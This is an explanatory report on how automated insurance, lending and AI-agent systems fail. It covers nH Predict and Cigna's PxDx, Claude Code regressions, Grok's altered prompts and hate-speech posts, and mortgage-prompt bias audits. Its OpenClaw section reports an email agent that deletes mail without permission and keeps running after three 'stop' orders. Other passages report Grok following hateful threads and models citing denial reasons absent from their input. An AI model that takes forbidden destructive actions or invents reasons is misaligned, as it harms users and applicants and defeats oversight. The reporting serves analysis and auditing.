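The Online Journalism Awards entry also reports that employees who did not stay close to the predictions faced dismissal. The company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when staff argued that a patient needed more time, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). UnitedHealth rejects this account, saying in a statement quoted by Futurism that medical directors make adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria and do not base them on a tool or on a performance goal "tied to any single quality metric."

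#### The insurer's account

UnitedHealth gave a fuller description under oath in February 2026, in declarations accompanying UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). NaviHealth has about 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who follow patients during their stays. They can approve further care but cannot refuse it. When a coordinator can't establish that the care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, for an individual decision. UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a planning aid that helps coordinators arrange home care or order safety equipment before the patient leaves.

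According to the insurer, coordinators also use the tool to set the date for a medical necessity review, at which they either authorize more days or refer the case to a physician. The forecast can therefore affect a patient even if no physician sees it. An earlier review means an earlier chance of denial, much as a higher cut-off at EviCore means more reviews. UnitedHealth says that coordinators remain responsible for the schedule and use clinical judgment, so it is important to know whether they also had a target to meet.

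Two details complicate the claim that physicians decided independently. Until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for nursing-home admission to a medical director, although UnitedHealth says the directors never relied on these reports to deny care. In Walter's case, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, according to STAT's story on the Pulitzer Prizes page. This shows that the forecast could enter a physician's reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the estimate drove the decision, and it was one case from 2019 at a different insurer.

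#### A wrong model or an enforced one

The claim that nH Predict is inaccurate and the claim that naviHealth made its staff follow it are independent and rest on different evidence, but critics often conflate them.

The best-known evidence that nH Predict is inaccurate is a "90 percent error rate". *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) traces the figure to the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The suit alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and the other 99,800 denials would never be reviewed on appeal. The true share of wrongful denials could be far below 90 percent, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but it could also be high, because many sick people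 never appeal. According to Potter, more than 80 percent of appeals against prior authorization denials made in 2023 succeeded across Medicare Advantage plans as a whole, so a high reversal rate is not unique to nH Predict.

A reversal also means that the denial was wrong, not necessarily that the forecast was. Suppose nH Predict correctly forecasts that patients like Walter stay 16.6 days on average. Some of them still need much longer, so an insurer that treats the average as a limit can cut off many patients too soon. Medicare coverage of a nursing-home stay depends partly on whether the individual patient needs skilled care every day, which can't be determined from the average stay of similar patients.

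The evidence that staff had to follow the tool comes mainly from internal documents and employees' accounts that STAT reported. It is more direct than the appeal figures because a written target shows what the company instructed staff to do, regardless of who appeals. UnitedHealth's denial concerns how its physicians decide and does not by itself explain the purpose of a 1 percent target.

The target would also have made it misleading to test the model by comparing predicted stays with actual ones. A woman with a forecast of 15 days might need 25. If her insurer stops paying on day 15 and her family, unable to afford the bill, takes her home on day 16, the records show an error of one day. The more strictly staff enforce the forecast, the more accurate it appears, so an auditor could find that the model improved between 2022 and 2023 when only the target had changed. If naviHealth added such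 stays to its database, later forecasts would be based on them too. For a fair test, the auditor would need patients whose insurers did not use the forecast, such as similar people in traditional Medicare. NaviHealth had published no studies of the tool's real-world performance when STAT wrote about it in March 2023.

If the reports are right, the staff target was a failure outside the model, even if the model's forecasts were also poor. NaviHealth could have dropped the target without changing nH Predict, and a coordinator could then have authorized ten more days without having to make up for them elsewhere.

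#### The Lokken lawsuit

The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken, who was 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, as Potter recounts. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith proceed. The contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make its decisions.

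The surviving case is therefore about who decided, and the plaintiffs could win it without proving that a single forecast was wrong. The fight over documents followed the same line. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins issued on March 9, UnitedHealth had to produce:

- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers aimed for, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions
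- records of how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on care after a hospital stay
- its internal AI Review Board's documents about the tool
- the names of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class

UnitedHealth did not have to produce the tool's data, rules, source code or the medical guidelines behind it, because Elkins was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. UnitedHealth had argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care, but Elkins called documents about the coordinators directly relevant. An audit of the learned model would mostly need the material UnitedHealth did not have to produce, starting with the data and code, and could be completed without anyone asking about staff targets.

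The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' case, but it can't show how much the tool contributed, because the insurer brought in a new contractor and new reviewers at the same time.

UnitedHealth was later given until April 29 to hand over the documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In August it asked to add a defense under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs seek damages, arguing that members overpaid for insurance because UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny claims. They objected in their *Plaintiffs' Response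 to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the request came more than a year late. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted the request on September 1 and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts, according to its *Minute Entry* (2026).

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, denies liability and notes that the court has not certified a class. The latest filing that Georgetown Law lists is a scheduling order of September 18, 2026. The court has not decided whether nH Predict took the place of physicians.

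### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna faces a separate suit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in a federal court in California over its claims system, PxDx (short for "procedure" and "diagnosis"). The software reportedly compares the procedure code on a claim with the diagnosis code and flags pairs that do not match Cigna's list. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that Cigna's doctors then denied the flagged claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna was still fighting the case in September 2026.

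An audit of learned models might leave out a list of code pairs because the list is a set of rules. An auditor who did test the software would probably find that it matched codes correctly. In a hypothetical case, a doctor orders a vitamin D test for a woman with a bone disease but enters the code for the tiredness that brought her in. The list allows the test for bone disease but not for tiredness, so the software flags the claim as its owner intended. A physician would have to open her file, rather than sign a batch of denials, to see the bone disease and pay the claim.

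If the allegation is true, the human review was mostly nominal. At one denial a second, a doctor would deny 3,600 claims in an hour, 240 times the hourly minimum of 15 that Miller's supervisor set at EviCore. Timestamps would show how long doctors spent on each claim if Cigna logged both when a doctor opened it and when the denial went out. An auditor could then read the medical records for a sample of denied claims and count how many Cigna should have paid.

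### Carelon's fax machines

The simplest alleged failure happened before any software or reviewer had considered the request. Carelon, EviCore's largest competitor and part of the insurer Elevance Health, paid $13 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit over how it had handled coverage requests under its earlier name, AIM. The plaintiffs alleged, among other things, that the company had set its fax machines to receive only 5 to 10 pages and then denied longer requests for lack of documentation. Carelon denied the allegations and admitted no fault, ProPublica reports.

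Suppose a doctor faxes 14 pages, and the scan that justifies surgery is on page 12, but the machine stops at page 10. A reviewer reads the ten pages, finds no scan, and correctly denies the request under a guideline that requires one. A learned model that scored the same pages might also correctly give the request a poor chance of approval. Retraining the reviewer or the model would not help the patient, because neither received page 12. The company could prevent the denial by raising the page limit or asking the doctor for the missing pages.

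An audit of the reviewers could miss this too. If the auditor sampled the company's own files, each file would lack its last pages, and each denial for missing documents would look justified. EviCore says it most often denies requests because doctors leave out necessary information. That may well be true, but a label such as "incomplete" doesn't show whether the doctor omitted the pages or the insurer lost them. To find out, an auditor has to compare the doctor's copy with the insurer's. Counting the pages in each file would be an easier first check, since a fax limit would leave a suspicious number of requests at exactly the same length.

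## Failures in prompts and agent scaffolds around an unchanged model

Some of the most detailed public accounts of failures in prompts and scaffolds come from outside lending and insurance. A coding assistant, a chatbot and an email agent each failed largely because of the text that the surrounding software gave the model or left out. In lending, researchers have tested prompts by changing a sentence or two and counting the applicants refused.

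### What the model receives

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to send all the text the model will work from each time. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If the model requests a file, the scaffold reads it, adds the contents to the end of the text and calls the model again. The cycle continues until the model writes a message to the user, and a single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

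In Codex, the text for one call includes:

- standing instructions, some of which vary with the model
- descriptions of the tools the model may use
- permissions, such as which folders it may change and when it must ask the user first
- the user's own saved instructions and the current working folder
- the conversation so far, with every tool result, and the user's latest message

Scaffolds also send settings, such as how much the model should reason before it answers, and many add retrieved text. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, some applications search for relevant passages before calling the model, while others let the model look things up as it works. If a bank's search returned a page from last year's credit manual, the model would apply last year's rule.

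A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. When a conversation nears that limit, many scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context" whose importance becomes clear only later. Even when the input fits, models recall details less accurately as the window fills.

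### Three changes to Claude Code

In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), Anthropic traced about a month of complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent, to three changes in the software around its models. The changes did not affect the company's API, through which other firms call the same models directly. Testing the models through the API in those weeks would therefore not have revealed the problems.

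**Reasoning effort.** On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. The company's evaluations showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks at medium effort, and it decided that the tradeoff was worth it. Users disagreed. They could switch back to high effort, but most stayed on the default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. Like the cut-off at Carol Dietz's bank, the default was a single value that a product team could change without changing the model.

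**Deleted reasoning.** Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made each edit. To save money, Anthropic's servers also temporarily cache recently processed text. This cache expires while a user is away, which makes resuming a long session expensive. On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to reduce that cost by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

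The code instead deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

In a hypothetical lending version, a model reading Dietz's bank statements identifies a monthly $400 deposit as a transfer from her own savings and excludes it from her income. The reviewer returns from a 70-minute lunch and asks a few more questions. The deposits are still in the conversation, but the model's reason for excluding them is gone, so its next estimate of her monthly income might be $400 too high.

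The bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test that finishes in a few minutes would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause and released a fix on April 10.

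The company later reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code repositories, the reviewer found the bug when it used the Opus 4.7 model but missed it with Opus 4.6. The extra repositories mattered because the bug involved Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning feature together.

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. When Anthropic released the model on April 16, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final responses, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limit on April 20.

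The first set of evaluations was too narrow, but a drop of this size is easy to miss even with the right evaluation. Suppose a model solves 70 percent of 500 tasks. Two independent runs would typically differ by about 3 points by chance alone, so one run before the change and one after would provide little evidence of whether performance had dropped.

The model also contributed to this third failure. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, so an instruction to write less probably cut text that was helping the model. Even so, deleting one sentence from the prompt was enough to fix the problem.

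The three changes were hard for outsiders to tell apart because they reached different users at different times. From March 26 to April 7, two were active at once. The combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first could not distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It will give changes that might reduce intelligence a trial period and a gradual release. More employees will use the exact public version of the product, and the code reviewer will have access to more repositories. These measures are sensible for prompts but address the caching bug less directly, since they do not include a test of sessions left idle.

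### Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, someone changed its prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement reported by IT-Online, xAI said the change was unauthorized and violated its policies. That month Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

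xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports. The company did not disclose who it was. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Two sets of instructions may have contributed. According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, xAI had updated the public prompt over the July 4 weekend to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI attributed the posts to different instructions, which the company had retired. It said an update to code upstream of the bot began adding them on the night of July 7 and stayed live for 16 hours, according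 to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI looked for the cause by removing parts of the instructions and testing the result, much as Anthropic did. Its statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, blames three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, xAI says, these lines led Grok to follow the earlier posts instead of refusing.

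The company also described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*. This description fits the repair, since xAI removed the code and the retired instructions without announcing any retraining, but it explains Grok's behavior less well. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the content had to come from users' posts, the model's training or both. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, because such models learn from unfiltered online text. Musk complained that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI could measure the model's contribution by giving the same three lines and the same threads to several other models and counting how many produce hate speech.

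The May remedies might not have caught the July failure. A review of prompt edits may not catch a code update that inserts extra text, and people who read the published prompt would probably not have seen the retired lines. To see them, they would have needed a log of the full text that reached the model.

### OpenClaw and the lost instruction

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort email. In February 2026 she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting mail anyway. In posts quoted by Willison (2026), Yue explains that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

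Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had succeeded for weeks on a test inbox. Yue called trusting it a "rookie mistake", but the specific gap in the test was the size of the inbox. Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and each email takes 500. A test inbox of 50 emails would fill only 25,000 tokens, so it would never trigger compaction, however often the user repeated the test. An inbox of 5,000 emails would need 2.5 million tokens.

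Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it trashed or archived hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. All three rely on Yue's account, and nobody has published the agent's logs.

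Compaction can explain why the agent started, but not why it continued after Yue told it to stop. Her screenshots show that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with a comment describing a "nuclear option" for old mail, until she ran to the computer and shut it down. The screenshots don't show whether the scaffold passed her messages to the model. If it did, the model didn't follow three plain orders, and its own behavior was a large part of the failure. If the scaffold held new messages until the current task was over, the model never received them.

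The agent's earlier task may also have contributed. It was already archiving old email from other accounts when Yue gave it the new inbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. If a summary kept "archive old email" but dropped the exception for one inbox, deletion would have looked like the assigned task.

The Daily Star also reports that the agent later told Yue it remembered her rule and had violated it. This is weak evidence against the compaction explanation, because a model can produce a fluent apology for almost anything and Yue's question may have put the rule back into its input.

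Two changes to the scaffold could have prevented the harm with the same model. The simpler one is to store the rule outside the conversation. In Codex, for example, compaction replaces the conversation but not the separate field for standing instructions, so a rule placed there survives. The model could still disobey the rule, so a stronger protection is code that blocks every delete command until the user approves it, whatever the model remembers. A bank whose agent drafts refusal letters would want a similar block on sending them.

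### Written policy as a prompt

A prompt can reach the model intact and still state poorly what the firm wants. Many organizations paste their official policy into a prompt and ask a model to apply it. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) argue that such policies are too general for this because they seldom specify when an exception overrides a rule or where one category ends and the next begins. The model then falls back on associations between words. For example, a lending policy might include the instruction "count stable self-employment income" without specifying whether a bookkeeper's income from one large client qualifies.

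Badhe and Tiwari kept the model and the policy text fixed and added a list of specific rules, which a second model had drafted from mistakes on 240 to 480 labeled examples. Adding rules is risky, because one that corrects some mistakes can break answers that were already right. The change in accuracy is:

change in accuracy = (errors fixed − correct answers broken) / number of cases

A rule that fixes 30 errors in 400 cases but breaks 22 correct answers raises accuracy by only 2 percentage points. To limit the breakage, the method checks exceptions before violations, states when each rule does not apply, and requires the model to cite the rule it used. Rules that break too many correct answers are revised.

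Across three tasks, two on offensive speech and one on unfair contract terms, the added rules raised the model's score by 4.2 to 11.1 points on a 100-point measure that weights each category equally. They also cut false accusations in posts about protected groups by up to 24.1 percentage points. The model did not change, so these gains came from instructions that the original policy lacked. The study did not cover lending, where correct answers are harder to label because a bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

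### An audit of mortgage prompts

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested prompts on mortgage decisions. They started with real 2023 applications that lenders in five US states had denied, all from neighborhoods with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. For each one, they made a second version with the same income, loan, debts and property value ratio, changing only the neighborhood's minority share and relative income to those of a mostly White neighborhood in the same metropolitan area. They matched the two neighborhoods' relative incomes to within 10 percent. The prompt never mentioned the applicant's race.

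This produced 8,373 pairs. Four small open models judged both versions under four prompts, for a total of 267,936 evaluations. The baseline prompt asked the model to approve or deny the loan and to choose reasons from the nine standard codes that lenders report to the government. The other three each added one instruction:

- The **soft** prompt asked for fair decisions that comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.
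- The **explicit** prompt said that neighborhood demographics must not influence the decision or the reasons.
- The **role** prompt cast the model as a fair lending examiner and warned that using neighborhood demographics would be illegal.

With the baseline prompt, three of the four models denied the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 percent of applications, compared with 34.0 percent for the same applicants in White neighborhoods. Mistral-7B had almost no gap.

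The added instructions had inconsistent effects. The table shows the gap in denial rates, in percentage points, averaged over 15 combinations of state and group.

| Model | Baseline | Explicit | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | near zero | 1.8 |

The explicit prompt more than halved the gap for one model and slightly widened it for another. The soft prompt, perhaps the one a compliance department is most likely to write, widened Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

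#### Differences in the reasons

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the reasons for denial in pairs where the model had denied both versions. The version with the minority neighborhood usually received more reasons. Mistral, which looked fair on approvals, gave an average of 3.47 reasons to applicants in Hispanic neighborhoods of New York and 2.56 to the same applicants in White neighborhoods. It cited "Other" in 51.3 percent of the denials for Hispanic neighborhoods and 7.7 percent of those for White neighborhoods.

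Some reasons had no basis in the application. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version adapted for finance, gave credit history as a reason in 52.6 percent of denials for Black neighborhoods in Georgia and 45.9 percent for matched White neighborhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history. A lender that copied such a reason into an adverse action notice would mislead the applicant, as the reasons from Earnest's drop-down menu allegedly did.

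Anti-bias instructions often worsened the disparity in how models used "Other" as a reason. Models cited it significantly more often for minority neighborhoods in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group at baseline, and in 35 under the soft anti-bias prompt. Qwen began giving these applicants fewer specific reasons and citing "Other" more. An auditor who counted only the number of reasons might have recorded this as an improvement, even though it leaves applicants with less to correct or dispute.

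#### Why an earlier study found that a prompt helped

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, got a much more encouraging result. They varied the credit score and the applicant's stated race in 1,000 real loan applications. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher. Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law removed about 70 percent of the approval gap and 30 percent of the rate gap.

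The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. Bowen and colleagues tested the instruction only where the prompt stated the applicant's race, so the model could easily identify what to ignore. A neighborhood's minority share is a less obvious signal. But that difference can't be the full explanation, because the explicit prompt in the later audit named that field and Qwen's gap still grew.

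The two studies also used different models and prompt formats. GPT-4 Turbo was a leading commercial model in 2024, while the audit used small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Agarwal and colleagues sent every prompt in one fixed chat format instead of the format each model was trained on. They acknowledge that this can change how strongly the system message influences a model, and they put their anti-bias instructions in that message. Bowen and colleagues put their instructions directly before each question.

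Finally, the two studies used different loan applications. The later audit used only loans that lenders had refused and gave the models no credit score, so there were more doubtful cases in which the neighborhood could change the decision. In the earlier study, real lenders had approved 92 percent of the loans, and the prompt included a credit score. The approval gap in that study still grew to 13.3 points for applicants with low scores.

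*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides evidence from hiring that the details surrounding an anti-bias prompt affect whether it works. Such prompts worked when the model was given a simple résumé task. When the researchers added a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, gaps of up to 12 percent in interview rates appeared. The gaps favored Black and female candidates, the opposite direction from the mortgage studies. Leading commercial models of the time also showed these gaps, so the prompts don't fail only on small models. Editing the model's internal representations of race and gender reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percent, but this requires access to the model's internals.

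A lender could more simply close the gaps in the mortgage audit by having the scaffold remove the neighborhood fields. The two versions of each application differed only in those fields, and the models ran with randomness turned off. Without the fields, both versions would have produced identical prompts and identical decisions, so every gap in that test would have been zero. A real file would still contain other clues to race. When Bowen and colleagues signaled race through names alone, approvals still differed by 1.3 points, and when they signaled it through cities, interest rates differed by 0.06 points.

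These experiments don't show why the anti-bias instruction worked in one mortgage study and not the other. A follow-up could test Bowen and colleagues' wording of the instruction on the 8,373 pairs, using each model's own chat format, and then repeat the test with credit scores added. If the gaps closed in the first test, the earlier failure was probably due to the format or the wording. If they closed only once credit scores were added, the models had probably been using the neighborhood as a substitute for the missing score.

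## How acceptable parts combine into a harmful whole

In most of the failures above, a careful check of one part could have found the fault, such as a wrong fee or a retired line in a prompt. A pipeline can also do harm when every part passes its own check, often because the parts' effects multiply.

### Pass rates multiply

Suppose an applicant must pass a lender's rules, then its scoring model, then a document check. A group's approval rate is:

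approval rate = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Here r₁ is the share of the group that passes the rules, r₂ is the share of those people who also pass the model, and r₃ is the share of people passing both who also pass the document check. Because the rates multiply, the ratios between two groups' rates multiply too, as in this invented example.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | B's pass rate ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|
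| Apply | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Pass the rules | 900 (90%) | 720 (72%) | 0.80 |
| Pass the model | 540 (60%) | 389 (54%) | 0.90 |
| Pass the document check | 513 (95%) | 332 (85.5%) | 0.90 |
| Approved, of all who applied | 51.3% | 33.2% | 0.648 |

A common US benchmark for such ratios is the four-fifths rule of thumb from federal hiring guidelines. It treats a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as a warning sign of disparate impact. The rule was written for employers but is easy to apply to loans. In the example, the teams that own the rules, the model and the document check could each truthfully report a ratio of at least 0.80, while the lender approves group B at less than two-thirds of group A's rate.

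This can get worse with more stages. Three stages at exactly 0.80 give an overall ratio of 0.51. To keep the overall ratio at 0.80, three equal stages would each need about 0.93, and five would each need about 0.96. A lender that cares about the final ratio therefore has to set a limit for the whole pipeline and divide the allowance among the teams.

The hiring guidelines do cover the whole, which they call the "total selection process", according to the National Law Review, but their future is doubtful. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination. In the office's view, plaintiffs should have to prove that a specific practice caused a disparity. That would be harder in a case like the one in the table, where no single stage falls below 0.80. Crowell & Moring's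 *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency behind the guidelines, has also sent a plan to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Gaps in pass rates between groups can compound only if individual stages are allowed to have them. Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, prove that if two groups have exactly equal pass rates at every stage, they also have equal approval rates at the end. But requiring exact equality at every stage can mean selecting fewer good candidates. In simulations of two-stage selection on three standard datasets, requiring equality only at the end raised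 the share of good candidates among those selected to as much as 1.6 times the share under the stricter requirement. For a lender choosing 100 borrowers, that could mean 80 who repay instead of 50. The looser requirement also allowed large gaps at the intermediate stage. The simulations assume that the selector knows exactly how each feature relates to the outcome, which no real lender does.

### People the model never scores

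A second kind of loss can occur even when there is no difference between groups. In another invented example, a bank receives 10,000 files from applicants who meet its standards. A language model reads each applicant's documents and fills in their income, but on 2 percent of the files it fails and leaves the field blank. A knockout rule declines any file with a blank income field, so the bank wrongly refuses 200 people before the scoring model runs.

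Each part looks good when tested alone. An evaluation of the language model would show a 98 percent success rate. A test of the rule would confirm that it declines blank files and passes the rest. Validators of the scoring model would work with the 9,800 files that passed and might find nothing wrong.

The 2 percent is also an average. Suppose 1,000 of the applicants are self-employed and have messier documents, and the language model fails on 11 percent of their files and 1 percent of everyone else's. There are still 200 wrongful refusals, but 110 of them go to the self-employed, who are a tenth of the applicants.

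The bank can't find these people in its customer data. Every customer has an income on file, because the rule refused everyone without one, so the language model appears never to fail among customers. Repayment records, including the default rate, don't reveal the missing people either, because the bank never lent to those 200. If the bank retrains the scoring model on its customers, the new training data will also leave them out.

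If the bank refuses 3,000 people in all, a random sample of 150 refusals would include about 10 of the 200 people whose incomes the language model missed. Someone who read the documents in those files would find the missing incomes.

Selection by earlier stages also makes the effect of repairs hard to predict. Suppose the lender in the table rewrites its rules so that 90 percent of group B pass, the same as group A. If the later pass rates stayed the same, the overall ratio would rise from 0.648 to 0.81. But the model's 54 percent pass rate was measured on the 720 people who passed the old rules. The 180 additional people who pass the new rules all failed one of the old ones, and their finances may be weaker. If the model passes only 30 percent of them, the overall ratio rises to 0.74. To learn their pass rate in advance, the lender would have to run the model on the stored applications of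 people whom the rules refused.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, argue that a stage acting on only some people can't guarantee fairness for all of them. In their example, one school district can afford an after-school orchestra and its neighbor can't. Fair auditions can't help students in the neighboring district if they aren't allowed to transfer. Similarly, a better scoring model wouldn't help the 200 applicants with blank incomes.

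### Qualified for what?

Equal pass rates are a crude standard, because they ignore whether applicants are creditworthy. A common alternative is equal opportunity, under which qualified people in both groups have the same chance of approval. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, study a version with an adjustable factor:

P(approved | qualified, group B) ≥ (1 + ε) × P(approved | qualified, group A)

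They intend ε as a boost that corrects for past bias against group B. If the first of two stages meets this standard with a factor of 1 + ε and the second with 1 + δ, they prove that the whole pipeline meets it with a factor of (1 + ε)(1 + δ). The proof needs three assumptions:

- Nobody gets the final outcome without passing the first stage.
- The second factor compares qualified people who have passed the first stage.
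- The first factor compares people who are qualified for the *final* outcome, whatever the first stage itself is meant to check.

In their example, a company interviews 20 of 100 equally qualified applicants and hires 2. Ninety applicants belong to the majority and 10 to a minority. Without a boost for the minority, the company would hire an average of 1.8 people from the majority and 0.2 from the minority. If it triples the minority's relative chances at either the interview or the hiring stage, the averages become 1.5 and 0.5.

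Shortfalls also compound across stages. If each of two stages gives qualified people in group B at least 90 percent of the chance it gives those in group A, their chance of passing both stages can be as low as 81 percent of group A's.

Bower and colleagues acknowledge that the third assumption is the most likely to fail in practice. Different teams often run different stages, and each team has its own idea of a qualified applicant. Consider an invented lender with 100 creditworthy applicants in each group. In group A, 95 have standard pay slips, and in group B, where more people do casual work, 70 do. The document check passes everyone with standard pay slips and nobody else, so it is perfectly fair by its own definition of a qualified applicant. The scoring model then approves 80 percent of the creditworthy people who reach it from either group. The lender approves 76 of the 100 applicants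 in group A and 56 in group B, a ratio of 0.74.

This is consistent with the proof by Emelianov and colleagues that equality at every stage carries through to the end, because the proof assumes the same definition of a good candidate at every stage. The document team here used a different definition, and an auditor who accepted it would find no gap at the team's stage.

### Gaps that widen and gaps that cancel

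Group averages can conceal unequal treatment of individuals, so Dwork and Ilvento mainly use a stricter standard called individual fairness. It assigns every pair of people a distance between 0 and 1, which represents how different they are for the purpose of the decision. The difference in their chances must not exceed that distance:

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Suppose two applicants are 0.4 apart, and a stage passes one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. The stage is just within the limit for individual fairness, because the gap between their chances equals the distance between them. If they must pass two such stages, and the stages decide independently, their chances become 0.81 and 0.25. The gap is now 0.56, which exceeds the limit. As more stages are added, the gap stays above 0.4 until the ninth, by which point the stronger applicant also fails most of the time.

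Dwork and Ilvento prove a more general result for two stages that measure the distance between people differently. Suppose both stages allow some difference in how two people are treated, and the final outcome allows no more difference than either stage does. Then there are individually fair stages that combine into an unfair pipeline. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

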